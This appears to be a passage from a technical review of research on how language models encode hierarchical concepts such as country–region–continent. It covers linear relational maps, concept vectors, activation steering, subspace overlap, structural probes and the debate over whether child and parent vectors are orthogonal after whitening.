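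Chanin and colleagues compared these vectors with directions found by two simpler methods, training a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier) and averaging the activations of subjects that share an object. They also subtracted the vector for the original object, added the vector for another, and recorded how often the new object became more probable than the original. The results for Llama-2-7B are averages over relations.

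| Source of the concept vectors | Correct object (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted map, all object tokens, layer 21 | 81 | 78 |
| Inverted map, first object token, last layer | 74 | 78 |
| Support vector machine | 73 | 69 |
| Average of subject activations | 70 | 55 |

Using an earlier layer and all object tokens improved classification but not editing. In GPT-J, the inverted map was again better than the support vector machine for editing, but the difference in classification was not statistically significant.

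The examples used to fit W need to cover different objects. When Chanin and colleagues fitted W to a single example with the same object as the concept vector, such as one French city for "located in France", 31 percent of classifications were correct, compared with 69 percent when the example had a different object. They don't know why, but suspect that other objects keep the fit from becoming too specific. For a hierarchy, this suggests fitting one map to children of several parents instead of a separate map for each parent.

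The best layer for the subject activation also depends on the purpose. Editing worked best with concept vectors from earlier layers, while classification improved up to layer 19. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the model needing several layers to add facts to a name. At an early layer, the activation for a city may not yet contain information about its country.

### Why a truncated inverse works better

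A small example shows the problem with a full inverse. Suppose each activation has two numbers, b is zero, and W multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0.1. The parent activations are (2, 0) for "bird" and (−2, 0.5) for "mammal". A new child, "owl", has the activation (0.4, 0.6).

| | Full inverse | Rank-1 inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two numbers by | 0.5 and 10 | 0.5 and 0 |
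| Result for "bird" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Result for "mammal" | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| "Mammal" at length 1 | (−0.20, 0.98) | (−1, 0) |
| Inner product of "owl" with "bird" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Inner product of "owl" with "mammal" | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| Predicted parent | mammal | bird |

W itself maps the owl correctly. It sends (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.06), which is 1.2 away from "bird" and 2.8 away from "mammal". The error comes from the full inverse, which turns the 0.5 in the activation for "mammal" into a 5. After rescaling to length 1, the vector for "mammal" points almost entirely along the second direction, so any child with a large second number looks like a mammal. But W shrinks values in that direction to almost nothing, so the 0.5 probably comes from something other than the child's activation, such as the spelling of the parent's name or an error in the linear approximation. The rank-1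 inverse drops the second direction, so the 0.5 has no effect on the result.

Any map from children to parents is likely to have many weak directions. Japan and China have the same parent, so a perfect map would erase the difference between them. Fully inverting a nearly perfect map therefore mostly amplifies noise.

Discarding too many directions also causes problems. At rank 1, all concept vectors lie on one line, and since they have length 1, only two are possible. Two vectors can separate birds from mammals but can't separate 22 regions. Chanin and colleagues found that both classification and editing in Llama-2-7B were best near rank 200, which discards more than 95 percent of the 4,096 directions. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that edits became less successful above rank 256, while the uninverted map still predicted the next token equally well. The best rank therefore reflects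 a trade-off between losing information and amplifying noise. Because a noisier estimate of W could call for a lower rank, the best rank isn't a direct count of the dimensions a model uses for a relation.

### One map for each level and domain

Chanin and colleagues fit one map per relation, but in a hierarchy the same relation holds at several levels. Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. Sakata and colleagues' LHE therefore has a separate W and b for each step in each domain. The location and research-topic trees have three steps below the root's children, and the trees for persons, organizations and organisms have two, which makes twelve maps per model. Fu and colleagues also fitted several matrices, but they used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. LHE groups the data by level and domain, so one can compare, for example, the country-to-region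 map with the region-to-continent map.

Sakata and colleagues fit each map to eight child-parent pairs and repeat the fit with five random selections of pairs. They first remove every pair that the model gets wrong in a multiple-choice question, so the maps describe relations that the model can already identify. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves 25,037 of the 27,971 places at the lowest level of the location tree, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 lowest-level research topics.

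The activations in the main experiments come from the same multiple-choice prompt, which contains five solved examples followed by a child, a list of possible parents and a request for the best one. The child's name comes before its own list of options, so in these left-to-right models its activation can't depend on that list. But the computation from the child to the answer involves the list, so W may partly describe how the model picks an option rather than how it recalls a parent. Sakata and colleagues also ran LHE with plain prompts such as "Osaka is part of", which have no options.

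As in Chanin and colleagues' method, LHE uses the last-token vector for the child and an averaged vector from a later layer for the parent. For each model, Sakata and colleagues tried many combinations of the two layers and the rank of the inverse, and kept the one with the best average score for classification and steering.

| Model | Layers in the model | Numbers per activation | Child's layer | Parent's layer | Rank of the inverse |
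|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 12 | 15 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 12 | 21 | 160 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 20 | 27 | 192 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 25 | 28 | 256 |

In all four models, the inverse keeps between 3.9 and 5 percent of the directions. The input and output layers always differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, W maps an activation from layer 12 to one in layer 21. Applying the country-to-region map and then the region-to-continent map would feed a layer-21 vector into a map made for layer 12, so LHE tests each step up the tree separately.

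The remaining calculation follows Chanin and colleagues. For a parent c at a given level and domain,

```
ṽ(c) = average of W†(o − b) over the examples with parent c
v(c) = ṽ(c) / ‖ṽ(c)‖
predicted parent of a child with activation a = the c with the largest v(c) · a
```

Because W† is linear, averaging before or after the inversion gives the same result, so the vector for "part of Japan" is the average activation of the name "Japan", inverted and rescaled to length 1. Activations of Japanese cities affect it only if they are among the eight examples used to fit W and b. W can therefore be fitted on some continents and used to compute concept vectors for countries on others, but for the same reason, part of a concept vector could reflect the parent's name itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors gave the right parent for 52 to 93 percent of new children, depending on the domain.

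All concept vectors have length 1, so a parent can't have the largest inner product just because its vector is longer. The length of the child's activation doesn't affect the ranking either, since doubling it would double every inner product.

To steer the model from the original parent c to a new parent c′, LHE changes the activation h at the last token of the child's name:

```
h ← h + β ‖h‖ (v(c′) − v(c))
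```

Here β sets the strength of the change, and the factor ‖h‖ scales it to the length of the activation, which may differ between layers. Chanin and colleagues used β = 0.075 for Llama-2-7B. With this value and two perpendicular concept vectors, the added vector is about a tenth as long as the activation.

Both groups make this change at every layer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues change a single layer, so later tokens can still draw on the original activations from earlier layers. The criterion for success is also more lenient than Hernandez and colleagues', because the new parent only has to become more probable than the original one, not the model's top prediction. If a parent's name has several tokens, its probability is taken to be that of its least probable token.

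### A trained alternative to the Jacobian

LHE still estimates W from the averaged Jacobian. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) argue that this estimate is crude and takes a lot of computation, and propose training a probe instead. They give the model a text together with a question, such as what tense the text is in, and record the probabilities it assigns to "past", "present" and "future". The probe receives only the activation for the text without the question. It has one weight vector and one offset for each possible answer, and is trained to match the model's probabilities as closely as possible.

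The targets are the model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was poor at recognising subjective statements, but a probe on its middle layers could still predict its wrong answers fairly well. A fit can also be good for a trivial reason: if a model gives nearly the same answer to every text, the offsets alone are enough to match it. Valer and colleagues compute a score that flags such cases.

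In tests on tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity, the probe found linear relations that an adapted version of Hernandez and colleagues' method missed. None of these tests involved a taxonomy. On a taxonomy, the probe would produce a weight vector for each parent but no matrix from children to parents. It couldn't supply a vector for a parent missing from its training data, and there would be no maps to compare between levels.

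## What do differences between maps reveal about levels and domains?

LHE fits twelve maps to each model, one for each step up each tree. Within a domain, these maps usually find the right parent, but this doesn't show whether the model represents every step in the same way. It could relate concepts to their parents in one way throughout, in a different way for each domain, or in a different way for each level. To find out, Sakata and colleagues apply maps from one domain to another, measure how far two maps depend on the same directions, vary the number of directions a map keeps, and examine how the resulting concept vectors are arranged.

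### Subspace overlap

Singular value decomposition ranks a map's input directions by how strongly the output responds to them. Let V_A be a matrix whose columns are the r strongest input directions of map A, and let V_B be the same for map B. Sakata and colleagues define

```
overlap(A, B) = (1/r) · ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖_F²
```

The entries of V_Aᵀ V_B are the inner products between each direction of A and each direction of B, and the matrix's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. For each direction of B, the squares of its r inner products add up to the share of its squared length that lies in A's subspace. The overlap is the average of these shares, so it is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

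In three dimensions, a floor and a wall share one line, and their overlap is 0.5. If the wall leans to 45 degrees from the floor, the shared line still counts as 1, the other direction counts as cos² 45° = 0.5, and the overlap rises to 0.75.

Overlap compares the input directions that two maps use and ignores their outputs, so two maps can compute the same thing and still have an overlap of 0. In the geography example, both toy matrices map Japan, China and Turkey to the correct region, but their overlap is 0 because one depends only on the first two numbers of the vector and the other only on the last three. They can agree because the toy vectors are redundant. A country with a 1 for Japan's own edge, for instance, always has a 1 for Eastern Asia as well. Conversely, a map that swaps the two regions, sending Japan to Western Asia and Turkey to Eastern Asia, can have an overlap of 1 with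 the correct map.

### What to compare an overlap with

Two subspaces chosen at random also overlap a little. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/d. If the first r axes span A's subspace, the expected share of the vector's squared length inside that subspace is r/d. This holds for each direction of B, so the expected overlap is also r/d. For Llama 3.1 8B, with rank 160 and 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.039. For the other three models, it is between 0.042 and 0.05. The overlap between random subspaces of this size almost never differs from the expected value by more than about 0.001, so even an overlap of 0.06 is not due to chance.

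The overlap may have nothing to do with hierarchy, though. All the LHE maps for Llama 3.1 8B approximate what the same layers, 12 to 21, do to an activation. Some directions probably have a strong effect on those layers' output whatever the text is about, and a map from fruits to their colours would then share them too. Maps for non-hierarchical relations, fitted at the same layers with the same kind of prompt, would therefore be a fairer baseline than random subspaces. If the city-to-country and fruit-to-colour maps overlapped by 0.30, an overlap of 0.32 between the maps for two taxonomies would be very weak evidence of structure specific to taxonomies.

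The ceiling is also lower than 1 in practice. Each map averages only eight examples, so eight others from the same level and domain would give a somewhat different map. If two such maps overlapped by 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between domains would mean that the domains hardly differ, even though 0.55 is well below 1. Sakata and colleagues already fit every map to five random selections of examples, so they could compute this ceiling from those fits. They discuss neither the ceiling nor the floor from other relations. They report that overlap consistently decreases from one domain to another, which establishes the direction of the difference but not its size relative to the noise.

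### How many directions a map needs

Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of the inverted map and measured classification and steering scores, averaged over all domains. The scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions in all four models, so the researchers conclude that hierarchical information sits in a relatively low-dimensional subspace.

As with the earlier maps for single relations, the best rank partly reflects how much noise the inverse amplifies, so it shouldn't be read as the size of the hierarchy's subspace. The rank can also exceed the number of dimensions that the concept vectors can span. The location tree has five continents as parents at the top level, and their concept vectors can span at most five dimensions, so representing them doesn't require the other 155 directions of a rank-160 map. The concept vectors for the 22 regions can span at most 22 dimensions. Only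 at the country level, with 168 possible parents in Llama 3.1 8B after filtering, are there enough concept vectors to span 160 dimensions.

An average over domains can't show whether continents need fewer directions than countries, or whether organisms need more than persons. A separate sweep for each level and domain could show this if every sweep had the same number of parents.

### Moving a map to another domain

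Testing the persons map on places means keeping its W and b but computing new concept vectors from the names of countries or regions, since "athlete" is not a possible answer for Osaka. In Llama 3.1 8B, classification accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains. Steering was much less successful across domains than within one, and for some pairs it almost never worked. Sakata and colleagues infer that domains partly share the cues for decoding a parent, but that the features that affect the model's predictions are specific to each domain.

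The accuracy result could also arise because the activations for associated names, such as "Osaka" and "Japan", resemble each other. The inner product of a child with a concept vector would reflect that resemblance under any map that preserves enough of it. A map for a non-hierarchical relation, or a random projection of the same rank, might then also classify cities fairly well. If so, the accuracy across domains would not be evidence of shared cues about hierarchy.

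The fall in steering is harder to explain away, but part of it could occur because the transferred vectors steer too weakly. Concept vectors have length 1. If only a tenth of a transferred vector's squared length lies along directions that later layers respond to, the useful part has length √0.1, or about 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect vector. The correct parent can still have the largest inner product, because the ranking doesn't depend on the overall size of the useful part. But steering with the same strength β may be too weak to change the model's answer. Repeating the test with a larger β would distinguish vectors that are too weak from vectors that point the wrong way.

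Even if the maps do differ, the linear approximation may be the cause. A Jacobian is the slope at one point, and a non-linear function has different slopes at different points. Names of animals and cities have different activations, and their prompts contain different examples and options. The layers could therefore apply one non-linear computation to all domains and still yield a different linear map for each. "Domain-specific subspace" accurately describes the fitted maps, but the model may not have a separate mechanism for each domain.

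### Two kinds of tree over the same words

One way around this difficulty is to keep the words fixed and change the tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, did this with BERT-large and sentences from an English web corpus. They fitted probes for distance and depth in both the grammatical tree and WordNet, for positions in the sentence, and for randomly generated trees.

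Separately fitted structural probes are hard to compare dimension by dimension. Any probe matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, followed by a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The last rotation doesn't change lengths, so it doesn't affect the predicted distances, but the first one differs from probe to probe, so axis 7 of one probe does not correspond to axis 7 of another. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore train a single rotation for all tasks and give each task its own list of 1,024 stretching factors. Most factors shrink to almost zero during training, and setting those to exactly zero barely changes the scores. The remaining factors identify the dimensions each task uses, and because all tasks have the same axes, we can count the dimensions they share.

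Training all eight tasks together with a shared rotation lowered the average rank correlation over the six real tasks only slightly, from 0.891 with separate rotations to 0.883. The table gives the counts for layer 16 and the number of shared dimensions expected if each task's dimensions were chosen at random.

| Pair of tasks | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: distance and depth | 126 and 62 | 48 | 8 |
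| WordNet: distance and depth | 131 and 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Distance in grammar and in WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Distance in grammar and in word position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Distance in WordNet and in word position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Distance in grammar and in random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| Distance in word position and in random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

The grammar and WordNet probes share no dimensions, though about 16 would be shared if dimensions were chosen at random. Both probes select from the same set of perpendicular axes, so their subspace overlap is 0. Within each kind of tree, the depth probe mostly uses a subset of the distance probe's dimensions. The grammar and WordNet probes work on activations from the same sentences, so a difference in vocabulary between domains can't explain the separation, although the WordNet probe covers only nouns and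 verbs. Grammar is also linked to word position, which is unsurprising because many grammatical relations hold between neighbouring words.

The separation was complete at layers 6 and 16, where the WordNet and grammar probes did best. It was weaker at the first layer and almost absent at the last. Limisiewicz and Mareček caution that differently annotated trees might show some overlap.

The random trees show that a probe can use many dimensions because the structure it is trained to find is missing from the model. Probes for random distances used 262 dimensions, twice as many as the probes for any real task, because memorising arbitrary data takes capacity. Yet they reached a correlation of only about 0.2, even on the trees used for training, compared with more than 0.8 for grammatical distances in new sentences.

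### The arrangement of the concept vectors

Two domains could use different subspaces and still arrange their concepts in the same pattern, like two copies of a map pinned to different walls. To look for such a pattern, Sakata and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the concept vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Concept vectors from the same branch formed clusters, such as one for Africa and one for Asia. In separate analyses of single branches, the first two components often reflected depth, with countries in one area and regions in another. Other domains looked similar. (Nava and Wyart trace a coarse-to-fine order of components to word co-occurrence.)

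The separation by depth may come partly from the method, because each level has its own W and b. A concept vector is W†(o − b) rescaled to length 1, so before rescaling, all the country vectors share the term −W†b, which is different for the region vectors. The offset b is roughly the average output minus W times the average child activation, so the shared term includes a projection of that average, which is taken over cities for the country vectors and over countries for the region vectors. If city names and country names have different activations, the two groups of vectors will separate even in a model that doesn't represent depth as such. A depth direction fitted on locations that also ordered the levels of organisms would be better evidence that the model represents depth.

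Comparing the shapes of two domains is difficult because no concept in the organism tree corresponds to Japan. Sakata and colleagues use persistent homology, which describes the shape of each set of points without matching points in one set to points in the other. The method grows a ball around each point, all at the same rate. When two balls touch, their points join into one piece. Loops may also form and later fill in. The method records the ball size at which each piece or loop appears and disappears. For the pieces, these sizes are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, which is also used to turn a structural probe's distances into a sentence tree.

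The Wasserstein distance between two such records is the smallest total change that turns one into the other. For example, points on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6 join at gaps of 1, 1 and 4, while points at 0, 2, 4 and 6 join at gaps of 2, 2 and 2. Turning the first list of gaps into the second takes changes of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 4.

In Llama 3.1 8B, distances between two hierarchical domains were mostly between 0.3 and 2.5, while those between a hierarchical domain and a baseline were around 4.3. The baselines were random vectors and nouns sampled from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a general collection of American English. The matrices for all four models show the logarithm of 1 plus the distance. If the distances above use that scale too, 2.5 stands for about 11 and 4.3 for about 73. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical representations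 have a broadly similar shape across domains.

The baselines don't support that conclusion well, because they differ from the concept vectors in more than hierarchy. For the nouns, Sakata and colleagues used activations taken directly from the child's layer, whereas the concept vectors were averaged over the tokens of a name, passed through a low-rank inverse and rescaled to length 1. This matters because persistent homology is sensitive to scale. Doubling the points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 0, 2, 10 and 12 keeps their shape, but the gaps become 2, 2 and 8, and the distance from the original is 6. That is more than the distance of 4 to the evenly spaced points, which have a different shape. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, and are all about 1.4 apart if they are nearly perpendicular, while raw activations have no such limit. So any two sets of vectors processed in LHE's way could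 look similar to each other and different from unprocessed activations, even if neither set has a tree structure.

The choice of nouns is also a problem, because words from film reviews or the Brown Corpus also belong to hierarchies such as WordNet. A fairer baseline would run names from a flat list, or the same names with shuffled parents, through all the steps of LHE before computing the distances.

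### Differences between levels

The evidence so far concerns domains. The most direct test for levels comes from a Japanese-language conference paper that the same group published in March 2026 without peer review. In *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* ("Hierarchical concepts linearly inherent in language models"), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) applied maps fitted at one level to other levels of the same tree, using Llama 3 8B and four domains: locations, persons, organizations and organisms.

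For the top step, such as region to continent, accuracy was high no matter which level the map came from. But in most domains, steering worked best when the map came from the level being tested, and using another level's map weakened it more for the lower steps. Maps also overlapped less the further apart their levels were. Sakata and colleagues take this to mean that the directions that causally affect predictions are specific to a level as well as to a domain.

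The number of possible parents is one of several other things that change with the level. The dataset has 5 continents, 22 regions and 173 countries, so a random guess is right 20 percent of the time when the parent is a continent and 0.6 percent of the time when it is a country. High accuracy is therefore easier to reach at the top step with any map. The group corrects for chance when it reports scores within each level, but describes no such correction for transfer between levels.

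Names also differ between levels. "Eastern Asia" and "technology company" end in the names of their parents, "Asia" and "company". LHE takes the child's activation from the last token, so at the top of these two trees the activation may identify the parent simply because the child's name contains it. The kind of child changes too. At the bottom of the persons tree the children are individuals such as Lionel Messi, and one level up they are occupations such as "soccer player". The Jacobians for these two groups could differ for the same reason that Jacobians differ between domains.

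The number of parents also affects overlap. At rank 192, which this study used for its main results, two random subspaces of Llama 3 8B overlap by 0.047. If the region-to-continent map had five directions that matter, the city-to-country map contained all five, and the other 187 directions of each were random, the overlap would be about 0.07. That would suggest almost no relation, even though the lower map contained everything needed to identify a continent. So one level's useful directions can lie entirely inside another's even when the overlap between levels is low. Comparing the maps at a smaller rank, or weighting each direction by its stretching factor, would reveal this nesting.

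LHE's maps can't be chained to climb two levels, from Osaka to Japan and then to Eastern Asia, although one might expect this if the levels formed a single system. They can't be chained because each map's output belongs to a later layer than its input. The first map's output also represents an average over all tokens of "Japan", while the next map takes an activation from the last token alone. Inverting the first map gives a direction in the earlier layer, but this direction is shared by Japanese cities and is not the activation of the word "Japan".

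The Jacobian also cannot supply a map that starts and ends at the same layer. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so the activations of two tokens at one layer have no direct effect on each other, and the derivative is zero. Such a map would have to be fitted by regression, and there are few examples at the upper levels. A more practical test would be to fit a map directly from cities to regions and check whether its predictions agree with those of the city-to-country map. At present, the predicted country and region can conflict, because each step starts from the correct child regardless of what the previous step predicted. For the Chinese city of Leping, Sakata and colleagues obtained India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, which does not contain India.

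### A relation or a property of the answer?

A map may fail at another level because it produces the wrong kind of answer. If the city-to-country map extracts a country from any input, we shouldn't expect it to produce a continent when given a region. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this kind of behaviour in relations generally. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and recorded how often the result led to the correct next token. Their maps run forwards, from subject to object, and in most experiments they trained them on correct answers instead of computing a Jacobian.

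Christ and colleagues began with the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues in GPT-J. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several also scored above 70 percent on another one. In a larger set of 79 relations, chosen to include related ones, the relations formed blocks within which maps worked on each other's relations. Maps for the country of a landmark and the language of a country fell into one block, and maps for opposites of adjectives and nouns into another. Maps scored zero on relations in blocks that had no property in common with their own. The same blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as "country of X", from many kinds of subject and doesn't encode the specific relation between subject and object.

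Some of the blocks have less interesting causes. The map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative such as "biggest" often begins with the same token as its adjective. The maps for three relations about gender still scored around 65 percent when swapped with one another, but gender has very few possible answers, so a map that always produced the most common one might do about as well. This explanation is less plausible for countries, because there are many more possible answers.

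Christ and colleagues also found that the maps can share most of their parameters. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. A model with fewer than one million, which uses one shared projection for all subjects and changes only a small core for each relation, gave the correct token more often than separately fitted maps did. In the sizes they tried, a model that small has at most 100 shared input directions. Relations with no transfer between them can therefore still depend on a common subspace, and a low overlap between two separately fitted maps doesn't rule out a subspace that works for both. It is less clear how well the compressed maps generalise to new subjects, where they at least matched always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations.

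Except in arithmetic, the shared model could also generate a map for a relation it had not seen only when its training data included a nearly interchangeable one. After training on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", its maps for new operations were right 96 percent of the time. Numbers provide many closely spaced relations to learn from, whereas LHE's trees have two or three steps each, too few to tell whether the map for one level could be predicted from the others.

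The two accounts predict different results for hierarchies. If a map extracts a property, the city-to-country map should also work for landmarks and national dishes, and fail when applied to countries or regions. If it moves any concept one step up, it should work at other levels of the location tree and perhaps in other trees. The drop in steering between levels favours the first account, but LHE's classification test can't show which is right, because it only measures which of the supplied parent names fits best. Running the maps forwards between levels, as Christ and colleagues did between relations, would test both predictions directly.

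## Are child and parent vectors arranged at right angles, and why?

Maps fitted separately for each level don't show how a child's vector is positioned relative to its parent's. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to the parent's. The toy vectors for Asia and its countries have this form. Japan's vector, (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), is Eastern Asia's vector, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), plus (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to Eastern Asia's.

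### The argument from steering

Park and colleagues start with two requirements for steering. Adding a vector for "animal" to the last-layer activation should make all animal words more probable, without favouring birds over fish. Changing the output from a bird to a fish should leave the probability of an animal unchanged.

The formula for token probabilities translates these requirements into conditions on inner products. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by v · u₁ − v · u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the tokens' unembedding vectors, and this change is the same for every text. If v stands for "animal" and must not favour "sparrow" over "trout", it must have the same inner product with both, and so with every animal word. By the same reasoning, it must have a single, lower inner product with all other words, which is zero for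 a suitable choice of origin.

All animal words therefore lie equally far along the "animal" direction, and Park and colleagues use this distance as the length of the concept vector. Earlier work treated concepts as directions without a length, and subtracting one such direction from another isn't meaningful.

The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "animal" has one inner product with all birds, a lower one with all other animals, and zero with everything else. It represents the contrast between birds and other animals. Adding "animal" must not affect that contrast, so the vector for "animal" has to be perpendicular to the difference. (This last step treats the vectors that one adds to activations and the vectors that describe tokens as members of the same space, which requires a particular choice of coordinates.)

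The steps from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "fish" are both perpendicular to "animal", so their difference, "bird" minus "fish", is too. It also follows that the step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird", and the same holds for any two steps on a path down from the root. The tree construction behind the structural probe makes all steps perpendicular to each other, including those from "animal" to "bird" and to "fish", but Park and colleagues' theorem does not determine the angle between sibling steps like these.

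### Whitening

The theorem applies to exact concept vectors in the right coordinates, and a model's behaviour doesn't determine those coordinates. For example, doubling the first entry of every unembedding vector and halving the first entry of every activation would change the angles between the vectors but leave every probability the same.

Park and colleagues choose coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

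```
g(y) = C^(−1/2) · (u(y) − ū)
```

Here u(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. After whitening, every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.

Suppose the unembedding vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5. The vectors (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.95 before whitening. After whitening, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Whether two whitened vectors are perpendicular therefore depends on how the whole vocabulary's unembedding vectors are spread out, as well as on the two original vectors.

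Whitening makes a large difference in practice. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average from Gemma's unembedding vectors but did not whiten them, the predicted right angles did not appear. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few components, produced components with no coherent meaning when trained on unembedding vectors without whitening.

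### Estimating a concept vector

To get a vector for "mammal", Park and colleagues collect every word that WordNet places under it, such as "dog" and "tiger", and add plurals and capitalised forms. They keep the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, an open Google model with about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

Park and colleagues estimate the concept vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the average of the words' whitened vectors by the inverse of those vectors' covariance matrix. They don't use the average alone because the theory requires all the words to have the same inner product with the concept vector, and their inner products with the average vary a good deal. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the words differ. If the average is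 (1, 1) and the variance is four times as large in the first coordinate as in the second, the estimate points along (1, 4). The estimate's length is the average distance of the words' vectors along its direction. With far fewer words than dimensions, the covariance can't be estimated reliably from the words alone, so a standard correction pulls it towards equal variance in all directions.

### Tests on WordNet

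To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one to 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the held-out words onto it. They scaled the projections so that the tip of the concept vector was at 1. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also averaged about 0. A concept vector therefore generalises to new words only if the concept's words have something in common.

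They then calculated how steering with one contrast changes the log odds between pairs of words. The table gives the change, with the standard deviation over all pairs.

| Contrast added | Pairs from the same contrast | Contrast one or more levels down | Pairs from the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
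| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding the "plant to animal" vector multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 and leaves the odds of a mammal word over a reptile word about the same. But the odds for individual mammal-reptile pairs do shift, by a factor of more than 3 for a pair one standard deviation from the average. The large values in the second column are also partly due to fitting these vectors to all the words, including those in the pairs.

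The test for right angles is the cosine between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. This cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and also for verbs and in LLaMA-3-8B.

### Random concepts pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the same geometry appears without any hierarchy. They found it in categories made of unrelated words, in opposites such as joy and sadness, and in untrained unembedding matrices. They attribute this to whitening in a high-dimensional space, which makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular.

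The result for opposites is the least damaging. Golechha and colleagues expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but under Park and colleagues' theory, both contain the vector for "emotion", which makes their directions more similar. The other two results are a more serious problem, and a short calculation shows how they can arise.

Suppose every token has a random vector of length 1, all of them perpendicular to each other, and a concept vector is the average of its members. Take a parent with six unrelated members ("dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist", "diamond") and a child with the first three. With one coordinate for each token:

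```
parent p  = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6,  1/6,  1/6,  1/6)
child  c  = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3,  0,    0,    0)
c − p     = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1/6, −1/6, −1/6)
(c − p)·p = 3/36 − 3/36 = 0
```

The same result holds for categories of any size. If the parent has n members and the child has m, then p · p is n · (1/n)², or 1/n. Each of the child's m members is also a member of the parent, so c · p is m · (1/m)(1/n), which is also 1/n. The difference c − p is therefore exactly perpendicular to p, although the words have nothing in common. The calculation requires only that the child's members are a subset of the parent's.

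Gemma's 256,000 token vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02 above or below zero, and their lengths are nearly equal. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), the vectors in a whitened random sample in 768 dimensions had lengths of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.65. For normally distributed random vectors, the cosine in Park and colleagues' test also stays within about 0.02 of zero.

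This calculation uses a simple average, while Park and colleagues' estimator also corrects for the members' covariance. The correction has no effect when the members vary equally in all directions. This is roughly true of random or shuffled vectors, so the calculation explains why they pass the test. It doesn't directly apply to real concepts, whose members vary more in some directions than in others.

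### What the baselines rule out

Park and colleagues address both parts of the objection in the published version of their paper, and an appendix derives the subset effect for averages of random vectors. To control for high-dimensional geometry, they replace each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine is then far below 0, so they conclude that the many dimensions alone don't explain the right angles.

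This baseline is weaker than it looks. If c and p are unrelated and perpendicular, (c − p) · p equals −‖p‖². If they also have the same length, c − p is √2 times as long as p, and the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. If the parent's vector is half as long as the child's, the cosine is about −0.45. Random parents give strongly negative values because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. The control shows that a true parent shares something with its child, but shared words would be enough to produce this result, as in the sandwich example.

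In the more informative control, Park and colleagues select 70 percent of the words independently for each concept. About 30 percent of the child's selected words are then missing from the parent's selection, so the child's words are no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stays close to 0 with the real unembedding vectors but falls to about −0.2 with shuffled ones.

The calculation with averages predicts this value. If 70 percent of the child's selected words are also in the parent's selection, the cosine for perpendicular token vectors becomes

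```
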